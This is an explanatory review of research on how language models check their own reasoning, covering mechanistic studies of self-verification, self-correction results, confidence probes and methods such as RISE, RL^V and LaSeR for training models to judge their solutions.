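A low score doesn't prove that a check is fake. If an altered check contains an obvious mistake, a model that notices the mistake and ignores it gets the same low score as one that never used the check. Cutting the reasoning off immediately after the check also misses delayed effects. Deleting "let me check that" may not change the model's answer right away, but the sentence could have led to a recalculation that fixed an error several lines later.

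The scores do contain useful information. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy on MATH, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 examples shortened in this way, its average reasoning length on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488 with no loss of accuracy.

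The best evidence that some checks are decorative comes from cases where the earlier steps contained errors, the check corrected them, and the model still gave a wrong answer. The researchers tried to make the model use these corrections by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They took the pattern from the average difference in activations between high-scoring and zero-scoring steps. At the most effective layer, steering restored the right answer in about 51% of cases.

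Any disturbance to the network might produce some of this recovery. In a related test, the researchers steered models to disregard a corrupted step. Steering with a random pattern of the same size also restored 21% to 77% of right answers, depending on the model and problems. The researchers' own pattern did better in every comparison, but sometimes by only a few points.

### Switching off the check

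In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a check that does control what a model does next. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, the arithmetic game from the previous section. Training made the model's reasoning very regular: it tries one combination after another and marks each "(this works)" or, if the target is 28, "(not 28)". The researchers could therefore examine its activations just before each verdict. At most layers, a simple classifier could predict from these activations whether the model had reached the target, usually with over 90% accuracy.

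They then looked for the components that produce the verdict. An attention head is a part of the network that brings in information from earlier in the text. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 attended substantially to the target number in the prompt when the model reached a correct result, as would be expected if these heads were comparing the result with the target.

The researchers switched off these heads in 300 cases where the model had originally found and accepted a correct solution. In nearly all of them, the model rejected the solution and kept searching. Switching off only three of the 33 heads had almost the same effect. This check is useful even when it doesn't correct an answer, because it determines when the model stops searching. Comparing first and final answers would miss this, and would also miss the failed combinations that the check rejects before the model proposes an answer.

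Switching off the 33 heads had much the same effect on the original Qwen2.5-3B, which had no Countdown training and was given five examples in its prompt. Switching off the three heads was less effective in this model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced, which fits the evidence that base models can do some checking.

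R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was harder to disrupt, even when the researchers switched off hundreds of its 1,920 attention heads. It typically rejected a correct solution at first, then wrote something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." It seems to have had other ways to check the result.

Countdown is also unusually easy to check, because the prompt states the number the model has to reach. For most problems, a model has to check its answer against its own knowledge or work it out again. Lee and colleagues suspect that similar activations are involved in these checks, but they didn't test this.

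## How well do models judge their own solutions without special training?

Even without special training, models can often tell their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance when they give separate verdicts. How useful these verdicts are depends on the task and on whether the rejected answers are discarded or rewritten.

### The early dispute

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested pretrained Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on tasks including trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. A model first answered a question. A second prompt showed it the question and its answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)", which they called P(True).

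Answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. This difference grew with model size. But without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated (a calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70%). Adding examples improved calibration more than it helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped a lot with short answers, but less with mathematics and code.

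A year later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They asked chat models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. Accuracy fell in every case shown here unless the reference answer decided when to stop:

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | With the reference answer deciding when to stop |
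|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 36.5% | Not tested |

The results in the last column explain some of the earlier enthusiasm about self-correction. Two of the methods that Huang and colleagues re-examined had used the reference answer to decide when the model should revise. The model revised only wrong answers, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Someone using a model to solve a new problem doesn't have the reference answer.

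The wording of the prompts also mattered. Llama-2's accuracy in mathematics after one review ranged from 43.5% to 58%, depending on which of three review requests it received. In another case, self-correction appeared to help because the first prompt was poor. On a task of writing text that includes a list of required words, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the researchers put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

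The harm from self-review was large for Llama-2, and for GPT-3.5 on common-sense questions. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4-Turbo. Its mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91% after two reviews, a difference of at most three questions in a sample of 200. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the criticism to planning.

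### Detecting an error and repairing it

Huang and colleagues concluded that the fundamental problem was that models can't properly judge their own reasoning. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes similar earlier findings that leading models couldn't reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases. But accuracy after a review depends on the model both noticing that an answer is wrong and finding a better one.

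The runs that used the reference answer roughly measure repair alone, because a program detected the errors. GPT-3.5 initially got 24.1% of the mathematics problems wrong. Even with perfect detection, it fixed only about a third of these errors (8.4 percentage points). On the common-sense questions it fixed 57% of its errors, but these questions have five options each, so after one wrong answer, two blind guesses among the other four would succeed half the time.

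A verifier can also be good enough for discarding answers and still do harm when the model rewrites what it rejects. With p, t and f standing for solver accuracy, true acceptance and false acceptance as before, suppose a rewrite fixes a rejected wrong answer with probability r and spoils a rejected right one with probability s. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − f)r − p(1 − t)s

The earlier verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If rewriting fixes one third of the wrong answers it rejects (r) and spoils half of the right ones it rejects (s), the effect on accuracy depends on the solver. Out of 100 answers from a solver that is right 60% of the time, the verifier rejects 24 wrong answers and 6 right ones. Rewriting fixes 8 and spoils 3, so accuracy rises to 65%. With a solver that is right 95% of the time, the verifier rejects only 3 wrong answers but 9.5 right ones.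 Rewriting fixes 1 and spoils almost 5, so accuracy falls to about 91%. Discarding the rejected answers instead would leave a set that is 97.7% correct.

These rates are invented, but they show how Kadavath's and Huang's results can both hold. Kadavath and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answers a model approved, while Huang and colleagues measured accuracy after the model had a chance to change its answers. A strong solver has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones it could make wrong, so revision helps only if its verifier rarely rejects a right answer.

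### How much filtering helps

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, studied filtering without the rewriting. They define the generation-verification gap between a solver f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here J(f) is the average accuracy of the solver f, and û_g is the score that the verifier g gives each answer. The function w turns the score into a weight, which in most of the experiments is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With these weights, J(f[w(û_g)]) is the accuracy of the answers that reach the threshold. For self-verification, f and g are the same model.

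Suppose a model tries 47 × 36 eight times and gets it right six times. If it accepts five of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, accuracy on this question rises from 75% among all eight answers to 83% among the accepted ones, a gap of about 8 points. The overall gap is the average over all questions.

This gap resembles verifier gain, but it compares answers to the same question. It is therefore zero, no matter how good the verifier is, for the earlier solver that always gets the same 60 problems right and the other 40 wrong.

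Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example, 8 points out of a possible 25 gives a relative gap of about one third. This makes strong solvers easier to compare with weak ones.

They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers per question and one verdict per answer. The results for Qwen-2 were:

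| Qwen-2 size | School mathematics: accuracy | Gap | Relative gap | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% | 0.3 | 17.0 |

For the mathematics results, the model wrote a short justification and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, and the researchers kept answers that scored at least 8. Every model whose scores they plotted gave 10 more often than any other score, so the verifiers tended to approve answers.

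Song and colleagues report that with this method the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute. That holds for Qwen-2 and Llama-2, but in the older Qwen-1.5 family the 7B model had a smaller relative gap than the 4B (5.5% against 6.9%). The absolute gap showed no clear trend, and the relative gap showed none in two of the three instruction-tuned families tested. They also say the smallest models can't improve by filtering. Their results partly contradict this, since Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3 to 5 points when they ranked its answers by the probability it assigned to the word "Correct".

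The gap also depended heavily on the task. Filtering added almost nothing on trivia, as expected for questions of fact. However, the models judged trivia answers without writing out any reasoning, and a model might recall something useful while writing out a check.

Song and colleagues used 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, which should suit self-verification much better because a completed grid is easy to check, with four rows, four columns and four boxes. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's score from 8.8% to about 26%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore be too hard for a particular model to check reliably. The researchers suggest that these models' pretraining data contained plenty of checked mathematics but few checked Sudoku grids.

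### Does asking beat the model's original confidence?

A language model assigns a probability to everything it writes, so its answer already has a measure of confidence before anyone asks for a verdict. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tests whether a separate verdict improves on this measure, using two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

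The first baseline, LL-AVG, averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option, so that longer options aren't at a disadvantage. The model's answer is the option with the highest average, and its confidence is the probability that option gets when the averages are converted to probabilities across all the options. LL-SUM uses the sum instead of the average. To get the model's verdict on its own answer, Phalod showed it the option chosen by LL-AVG and measured the probability of "True" as the next word, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done.

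The table gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: verdict | ARC: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: verdict | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
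| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

On the science questions, the verdict was clearly the best signal for three of the five models. If Qwen2.5-7B answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, its error rate was 12% using the verdict, 15% using LL-SUM and 36% using LL-AVG. On TruthfulQA, the same model's error rate was 35% using the verdict and 26% using LL-SUM, though the verdict was still better than LL-AVG. TinyLlama's verdict was worse than chance on TruthfulQA because the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers.

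The comparison with LL-SUM isn't quite fair to either method, because LL-SUM sometimes picks a different option and Phalod scored it on its own picks. Some of the difference in error rates may therefore come from better answers rather than better confidence. But LL-SUM needs no second prompt, so anyone deciding whether a separate verdict is worth one should still compare against it. LL-AVG ranked answers on the science questions barely better than chance, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

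R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the only reasoning model in the study, and its poor results are hard to interpret. It got 28% of the science questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The method scores the options directly and reads the verdict from a single word, so the model produces no reasoning before answering or judging. TinyLlama also scored close to chance on these questions.

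Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its reasoning is shaky but miss a fluent falsehood it has learned. This explanation fits the results on the two benchmarks, though the benchmarks differ in other ways too. The verdicts on TruthfulQA were also more sensitive to the prompt's wording. Asking Qwen2.5-1.5B to "audit" its answer raised its TruthfulQA score from 0.55 to 0.62 but made almost no difference on the science questions.

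### Correctness in the activations

A model that misjudges its own answer may still have information about whether the answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for this information in the activations of six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each model's reasoning into pieces that each ended in a candidate answer, and recorded the activations at the end of each piece. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the candidate is right.

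For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH problems and 0.67 on logic questions. Its probabilities were well calibrated on problems like those in its training data. A probe trained on school mathematics worked almost as well on MATH but scored only 0.56 on logic questions, so what it learned was at least partly specific to the subject.

The researchers then used the probe to stop the model's reasoning on MATH once a candidate answer looked reliable enough. With a threshold of 90%, the model wrote 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6%. With a threshold of 85%, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of candidates saved a similar share of tokens but lowered accuracy by several points. This is good evidence that the model often keeps reasoning after its activations already indicate a right answer. It also fits the finding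 in *First Try Matters* that most later checks only confirm an answer.

The probe result is weaker evidence that the model's stated verdicts leave out information it has, because Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the model for verdicts. They compared the probe with how long the model kept reasoning. The probe was also trained on thousands of candidate answers already marked right or wrong, an advantage that an untrained verifier lacks. And it may partly detect how hard a problem is. Knowing that a question is easy helps predict whether an answer is right, but doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question.

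A model may leave some of its information about correctness unused because its threshold for answering yes is poorly placed. For example, a model might give its right answers a 97% chance of being correct and its wrong ones 85%. When asked for a yes or no, it would approve all of them, but a threshold of 90% would separate the two groups perfectly without further training. A few labelled examples could be enough to find that threshold.

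Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, provide a direct comparison of verdicts and probes, using OLMo 2 models whose training data are public. They asked multiple-choice questions about facts in that data and about news events after the models' release. They report that verdicts are reliable on familiar content and close to chance on unfamiliar content, but their results for individual models suggest another explanation:

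| OLMo 2 size | Academic facts from training: answers right | Verdicts right | Later news: answers right | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.5% | 28.0% | 33.9% | 61.3% |
| 13B | 79.8% | 62.5% | 38.2% | 49.5% |
| 32B | 83.0% | 83.8% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

The 32B model judged answers about familiar facts more accurately than answers about news it had never seen, but approving every answer on the familiar facts would have been right 83.0% of the time. The 7B model did better on the news. Rejecting every answer would have scored 24.5% on the familiar facts and 66.1% on the news, not far from the 7B model's actual results. Much of the apparent difference between familiar and unfamiliar content could therefore come from a general tendency to approve or reject answers. The news questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that all three models had failed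 in an earlier open-ended test.

A probe on the 7B model's activations scored 80% on the academic facts, while the model's own verdicts scored 28%. For the 32B model, the probe scored 71% and the verdicts 84%. Ye and colleagues use the probe score to measure how separable the information is inside the model, so probe and verdict scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 7B result suggests that a model's activations can be more informative than its verdicts, even when the verdicts are nearly useless.

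If so, training a model to verify may partly teach it to use information it already has, which should take less data than teaching it a new skill. A probe or a better threshold could also use this information without changing the model. But neither would help with a misconception if the activations show no sign of doubt.

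## How is verification trained as a second task?

RISE, which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Trust, But Verify*, is a simple way to train verification alongside solving. Other methods differ mainly in how the model gives its verdict and how much computation each verdict takes.

### One training step

A step of RISE runs as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 mathematics problems.
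2. A program scores every solution: 1 for a right answer in the required box, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the box, and −1 if there is no boxed answer.
3. A template turns 128 of these solutions into verification prompts. Each prompt contains the problem, the solution and the scoring rules, but not the reference answer.
4. The model writes eight verdicts on each of the 128 solutions, each with a short analysis and a score.
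5. The program compares each verdict's score with the solution's actual score. A match earns 1, a mismatch −0.5, and a missing score −1.
6. The solutions and verdicts go into one batch, which updates a single set of weights.

Liu and colleagues used PPO, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with GRPO and rewards of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model tries 47 × 36 eight times and gets it right five times. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29.

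One of the wrong solutions, which ends in 1,592, then becomes a verification prompt. The model judges it eight times, answering "incorrect" six times and "correct" twice. As in the first GRPO example, six of the eight are right, so each right verdict gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. The same update makes the text of the six rejections and the five correct multiplications more likely, and the text of the two approvals less likely.

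The reward depends only on the verdict, not the analysis. A model that rejects 1,592 because it thinks the product must end in 4 still gets +0.58. Liu and colleagues print a verdict that rejects a solution to a competition geometry problem. It lists four faults, mostly by saying that a theorem or calculation is incorrect, without working out a correct value for any of them.

Judging each of a problem's eight solutions eight times would take 64 verdicts. RISE avoids this by judging only a small sample. *From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead takes one verdict on each solution and standardizes the rewards across the eight verdicts. It multiplies the verdicts' contribution to the update by 0.2 so that solving remains the main task.

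Comparing verdicts on different solutions is less exact, because a verdict can get a positive advantage just because its solution was easy to judge. But this comparison still provides a training signal when the model approves everything. In that case, eight verdicts on a single solution would all earn the same reward, so their advantages would be zero. Across the five correct and three wrong solutions above, each right approval would get an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29.

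### Why the labels need balancing

With solver accuracy p, true acceptance rate t and false acceptance rate f as before, the share of verdicts that earn the reward is

p × t + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

When the solver is usually right, a verifier that approves everything can score higher than a useful one, so training on all the solutions without balancing correct and wrong ones would favour approving everything. Early in training, the solver may be mostly wrong, and then rejecting everything can score higher. For example, if the solver is right 10% of the time, a useful verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones scores 63%, while one that rejects everything scores 90%.

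If half the solutions are correct, the verifier's accuracy is (t + 1 − f) / 2. The useful verifier then scores 75%, while always accepting or always rejecting scores 50%. A verifier beats 50% exactly when it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones (t > f), and the same condition makes verifier gain positive.

Chen and colleagues, who train on verdicts alone, balance each batch in this way. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the size of the reward instead. If c of the G solutions to a problem are correct, accepting a correct solution earns 2(G − c)/G, and rejecting a wrong one earns 2c/G. In the worked batch, accepting all five correct solutions earns 5 × 0.75 = 3.75, and rejecting all three wrong ones earns 3 × 1.25 = 3.75, so the two kinds of solution carry equal weight.

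However, Zhang and colleagues use GRPO, and their formulas compare verdicts on the same solution. In each group, all the right verdicts get the same reward and all the wrong ones get zero, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scaling factor of 0.75 or 1.25. If six of eight verdicts are right, each right one gets +0.58 after the division, whatever the factor. If the code follows the printed formulas, the scaling matters only when the solutions to a problem are all correct or all wrong. Every verdict then gets zero reward and has no effect on training. This probably helps with balance late in training, when many problems have eight correct solutions, but the scaling does much less than the formula suggests.

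Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe any balancing. The choice of solutions to judge can also affect the solver. *V_1* (2026), which trains a model to compare solutions in pairs, warns that if both solutions in a pair are wrong, the solver may drift towards empty solutions that are easy to reject.

### How good were RISE's verdicts?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes on 8,523 problems from MATH and compared each with a model trained the same way but without the verdicts. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the highest score a verifier could get by calling every RISE solution wrong.

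| Qwen2.5 size | Solving: without verdicts | Solving: RISE | Verdicts right: without | Verdicts right: RISE | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

The models trained only on solving judged solutions correctly only a few percentage points more often than they solved problems correctly. A model that approved nearly every solution would score about the same. Much of the gain in verification accuracy under RISE therefore comes from learning to reject incorrect solutions.

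It is hard to show that the 1.5B model's verdicts are much better than giving every solution the same verdict. On AIME 2024, the model solved 2.9% of the problems and judged 85.0% of its solutions correctly, but rejecting every solution would have been right up to 97.1% of the time. Only on MATH did it do better than both approving everything and rejecting everything, with 75.9% accuracy against 54.6% for approving everything. The 7B model also beat both on AMC (72.5% against 55.9%), but its 48.6% accuracy on Minerva Math was well below the roughly 65% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

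Wang and colleagues' results look worse under the same comparison. Their method raised the verdict accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 32.9% to 37.1%, but the model solved 38.5% of the problems, so approving every solution would have been slightly more accurate. Nearly all of the gain came from AMC, where verdict accuracy rose from 25% to 40%.

RISE gives better evidence on which solutions the model should practice verifying. Liu and colleagues replaced the model's current solutions with a fixed set from the final version of a model trained only to solve problems, keeping the amount of verification data the same. Solving accuracy stayed about the same, but verdict accuracy dropped significantly. They also varied the number of verification prompts from none to as many as there were problems. Verdict accuracy kept improving as they added prompts, while solving accuracy rose, dipped slightly and rose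 again.

The training also had a small effect on in-chain checking. In one response, the solving-only model wrongly concludes that 222 is a multiple of 30 after showing that it is divisible by 2 and 3. The RISE model answers 2,220 and checks both the last digit and the sum of the digits. The share of 7B responses containing words such as "verify" or "recheck" rose from 5.5% to 6.5%, and the average accuracy of those responses rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. The accuracy gain is fragile because most of it comes from AMC, where the percentages correspond to 2 right answers out of 23 for the solving-only model and 10 out of 26 for RISE.

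### A verdict in one word

A RISE verdict takes a paragraph of text. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had already shown a method that needs only one word. Verifiers at the time often had a separate head, a small extra output layer that turns the network's activations into a score. *Generative Verifiers* instead treats the verdict as ordinary next-token prediction. The prompt ends with "Is this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." Training raises the probability of "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones.

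Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, combine this with reinforcement learning and call the result RL^V. The objective is

J = J_RL + λ × J_verify

J_RL is the usual objective for solving. J_verify is the average log-probability of the right word, and the verification coefficient λ sets its weight. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.2 after a wrong solution, that solution contributes log 0.2, or about −1.61. Raising the probability to 0.9 improves this to about −0.11.

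The label specifies which word should be more likely, so the model doesn't have to write any verdicts during training. A model that always outputs "Yes" therefore gets a strong correction from every wrong solution, whereas a GRPO group of eight identical verdicts would provide no training signal. Sareen and colleagues balance the labels by repeating examples from the rarer class.

The RL^V paper compared RL^V with models that have a separate verification head. It used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Leave-One-Out PPO, a relative of GRPO that compares each solution's reward with the average of the others. The models with a separate head were worse at both solving and verifying. RL^V's verdicts were about as accurate as those of a separate verifier trained on solutions saved from the same run, so sharing weights had little effect on verification accuracy here.

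The two tasks can still compete. With GRPO, increasing λ raised verdict accuracy from about 50% (chance on the balanced test set) to about 80%, but lowered solving accuracy from about 54% to 35%. With Leave-One-Out PPO, verdict accuracy improved by a similar amount, while solving accuracy peaked at around λ = 1 and then declined slightly. A value of λ that works well with one algorithm may therefore work poorly with another.

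At test time, Sareen and colleagues weight each solution's vote by its probability of "Yes". Suppose three of five solutions give 1,592, each with a "Yes" probability of 0.2, and the other two give 1,692, each with a probability of 0.9. A majority vote picks 1,592, but the weighted totals are 0.6 and 1.8, so the weighted vote picks 1,692.

On MATH500, RL^V needed up to 32 times fewer samples to match the ordinary model. The abstract reports a gain of over 20% on MATH, but with 512 samples for each model, the gain on MATH500 was 4%. On graduate-level physics questions, it was more than 10%. The ordinary model also judged solutions with a single word, without being trained to do so. This keeps the compute equal, but it may understate how well the ordinary model could do if it reasoned before judging.

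### Reading the verdict from an unused token

*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the verdict to one number that the model computes just after it finishes a solution. The method picks a token that the model would not normally write, such as a marker meant for image inputs, and trains the model so that this token's probability indicates whether the solution is correct.

Their derivation starts from the usual training problem for a verifier. Let x be the problem, y the solution and z the token that comes next. The verifier earns a reward r(z) of 1 if z is the right verdict and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The best possible verifier for this problem has a known form:

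π(z | x, y) = π_ref(z | x, y) × exp(r(z)/β) / Z

Here π is the trained model's probability, π_ref is the reference copy's, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take z to be the token c that means "correct". Its reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward the solution itself earned. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(c) = β × log(π(c | x, y) / π_ref(c | x, y)) + β × log Z

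Z would normally be a nuisance to compute. But the reference copy gives the unused token a probability of only about e^−23, and with β = 0.1 a reward of 1 multiplies this by e^10, to about e^−13. All the other tokens together still account for almost all of the total, so Z is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0. The reference probability also barely changes from one solution to the next, so Yang and colleagues replace its logarithm with the constant −23. The score is then

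score = 0.1 × (log π(c | x, y) + 23)

Training penalizes the squared difference between this score and the solution's actual reward. The model should raise the token's probability to e^−13 (about 2 in a million) after a correct solution and leave it at e^−23 (about 1 in 10 billion) after a wrong one. A score above 0.5 counts as approval. Even at the higher probability, the model almost never writes the token, so scoring solutions this way hardly changes its ordinary output.

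The choice of token matters more than the derivation makes it seem. Yang and colleagues put the probability of common words such as "Yes" at this position below e^−9. At e^−9, multiplying by e^10 would give about 2.7, so Z would be far from 1. They also found that values of β as small as 0.05, which raises the target probability for a correct solution to about 5%, harm solving.

Computing the score takes one extra token after each solution. Training needs no additional text, because it already computes token probabilities for the update. Yang and colleagues balance the labels by weighting each class inversely to its size. In a batch of five correct and three wrong solutions, each correct solution would get a weight of 0.8 and each wrong one 1.33, so each class would total 4.

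The reported F1 score is defined as the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. A verifier that accepts everything scores zero, and one that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones scores 72%.

| Starting model | Solving: GRPO | Solving: LaSeR | Verdict F1: GRPO | Verdict F1: LaSeR | F1 of a 72B reward model on LaSeR's solutions |
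|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0% | 72.5% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8% | 77.6% | 76.8% |

These verdicts are good given that they take only one token of computation. The solving gains are smaller and come partly from another change, in which LaSeR later mixes its own scores into the advantages with a weight of 10%. Without the mixing, Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.1%, slightly less than with plain GRPO.

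Yang and colleagues also tried training the model to write "Yes" or "No" directly after its solution, but this made it markedly worse at solving problems. The result resembles the trade-off Sareen and colleagues found with GRPO, although RL^V puts a question between the solution and the verdict. A task that forces a large change in the model's output at the end of every solution probably interferes with solving more than one that only adjusts a tiny probability.

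The method was less successful outside mathematics. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on general reasoning questions, the F1 score during training stayed between 65% and 70%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced the labels instead of a simple program, so some were wrong. Mixing the scores into the advantages made solving worse, so the researchers left it out.

### Do outside verifiers fail because they haven't seen the solutions?

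Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for training the solver to judge its own solutions. They argue that reinforcement learning makes the solver write in a narrow, unusual style that a verifier trained on ordinary data doesn't recognize. Their method keeps a buffer of solutions from the most recent training steps and has the model reason about each one before answering "Yes" or "No".

The evidence comes partly from a test of ways to choose among 16 solutions generated by a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained this way. On MATH500, taking the solution that an outside reward model scored highest gave 85.0%, a simple majority vote gave 86.0%, and a vote weighted by the model's own verdicts gave 87.2%. But the two verifiers were used differently, since the model's own verdicts adjusted a majority vote while the outside model's scores were used to select a single solution. On AIME 2025,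 the self-weighted vote scored 19.0%, below the plain majority vote's 21.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also had larger outside models judge the same solver's MATH500 solutions. They report accuracy and the standard F1 score, which combines precision with the true acceptance rate. Together with the solver's accuracy of 83.6%, these figures determine how many solutions each verifier accepted:

| Verifier | Verdicts right | Correct solutions accepted, of 418 | Wrong solutions accepted, of 82 |
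|---|---|---|---|
| The trained solver | 87.2% | 414 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 402 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0% | 411 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.2% | 418 | 49 |

The trained solver accepted 73% of its own wrong solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which had not trained on this solver's solutions, accepted about 60% of the wrong ones. So a strong enough model can judge unfamiliar solutions better than the solver that wrote them. Claude's lead was larger on AIME 2024, where it correctly judged 64.3% of the solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, against 56.7% for the solver itself.

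Even when models have similar ability, a verifier may do better on solutions like the ones it was trained on. RISE's verdicts were less accurate when the model practiced on another model's solutions, and LaSeR's 7B models judged their own solutions better than two outside reward models of the same size did. However, Sareen and colleagues found that a verifier trained alongside an improved solver also worked on the original model's solutions. Using the verifier to weight votes among those solutions scored 5% higher than a majority vote.

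A direct test would train an outside verifier on the trained solver's solutions. Sareen and colleagues came closest to this by training a separate verifier on saved solutions, and it did about as well as the shared one. This suggests that the benefit comes from training on the solver's solutions, which a second model can also do. If so, the main advantage of a single model is that it needs fewer resources.

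### Comparing the methods

Below, the effects on solving are changes relative to training on solving alone, except for RL^V, where they are changes as λ grows. The verdict figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Form of verdict | Source of labels | Extra computing in training | Models | Effect on solving | Effect on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
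| RISE, Liu and colleagues | Written analysis and score | Program | 1,024 verdicts per 8,192 solutions | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B, 7B | +0.4 to +1.2 points | Accuracy from 27–47% to 69–75% |
| GRPO-Verif, Wang and colleagues | Written pass or fail | Program | One verdict per solution | Qwen2.5-3B | +0.1 points | Accuracy from 32.9% to 37.1% |
| RL^V, Sareen and colleagues | Probability of "Yes" | Program | A verification update on each solution, with no written verdict | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Large loss with GRPO, peak near λ = 1 with Leave-One-Out PPO | Balanced accuracy from about 50% to 80% |
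| LaSeR, Yang and colleagues | Probability of an unused token | Program, or a 1.5B model outside mathematics | Almost none | OctoThinker-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, Qwen3-4B | +0.5 to +2.0 points in mathematics | F1 from 39–51% to 73–80% in mathematics |
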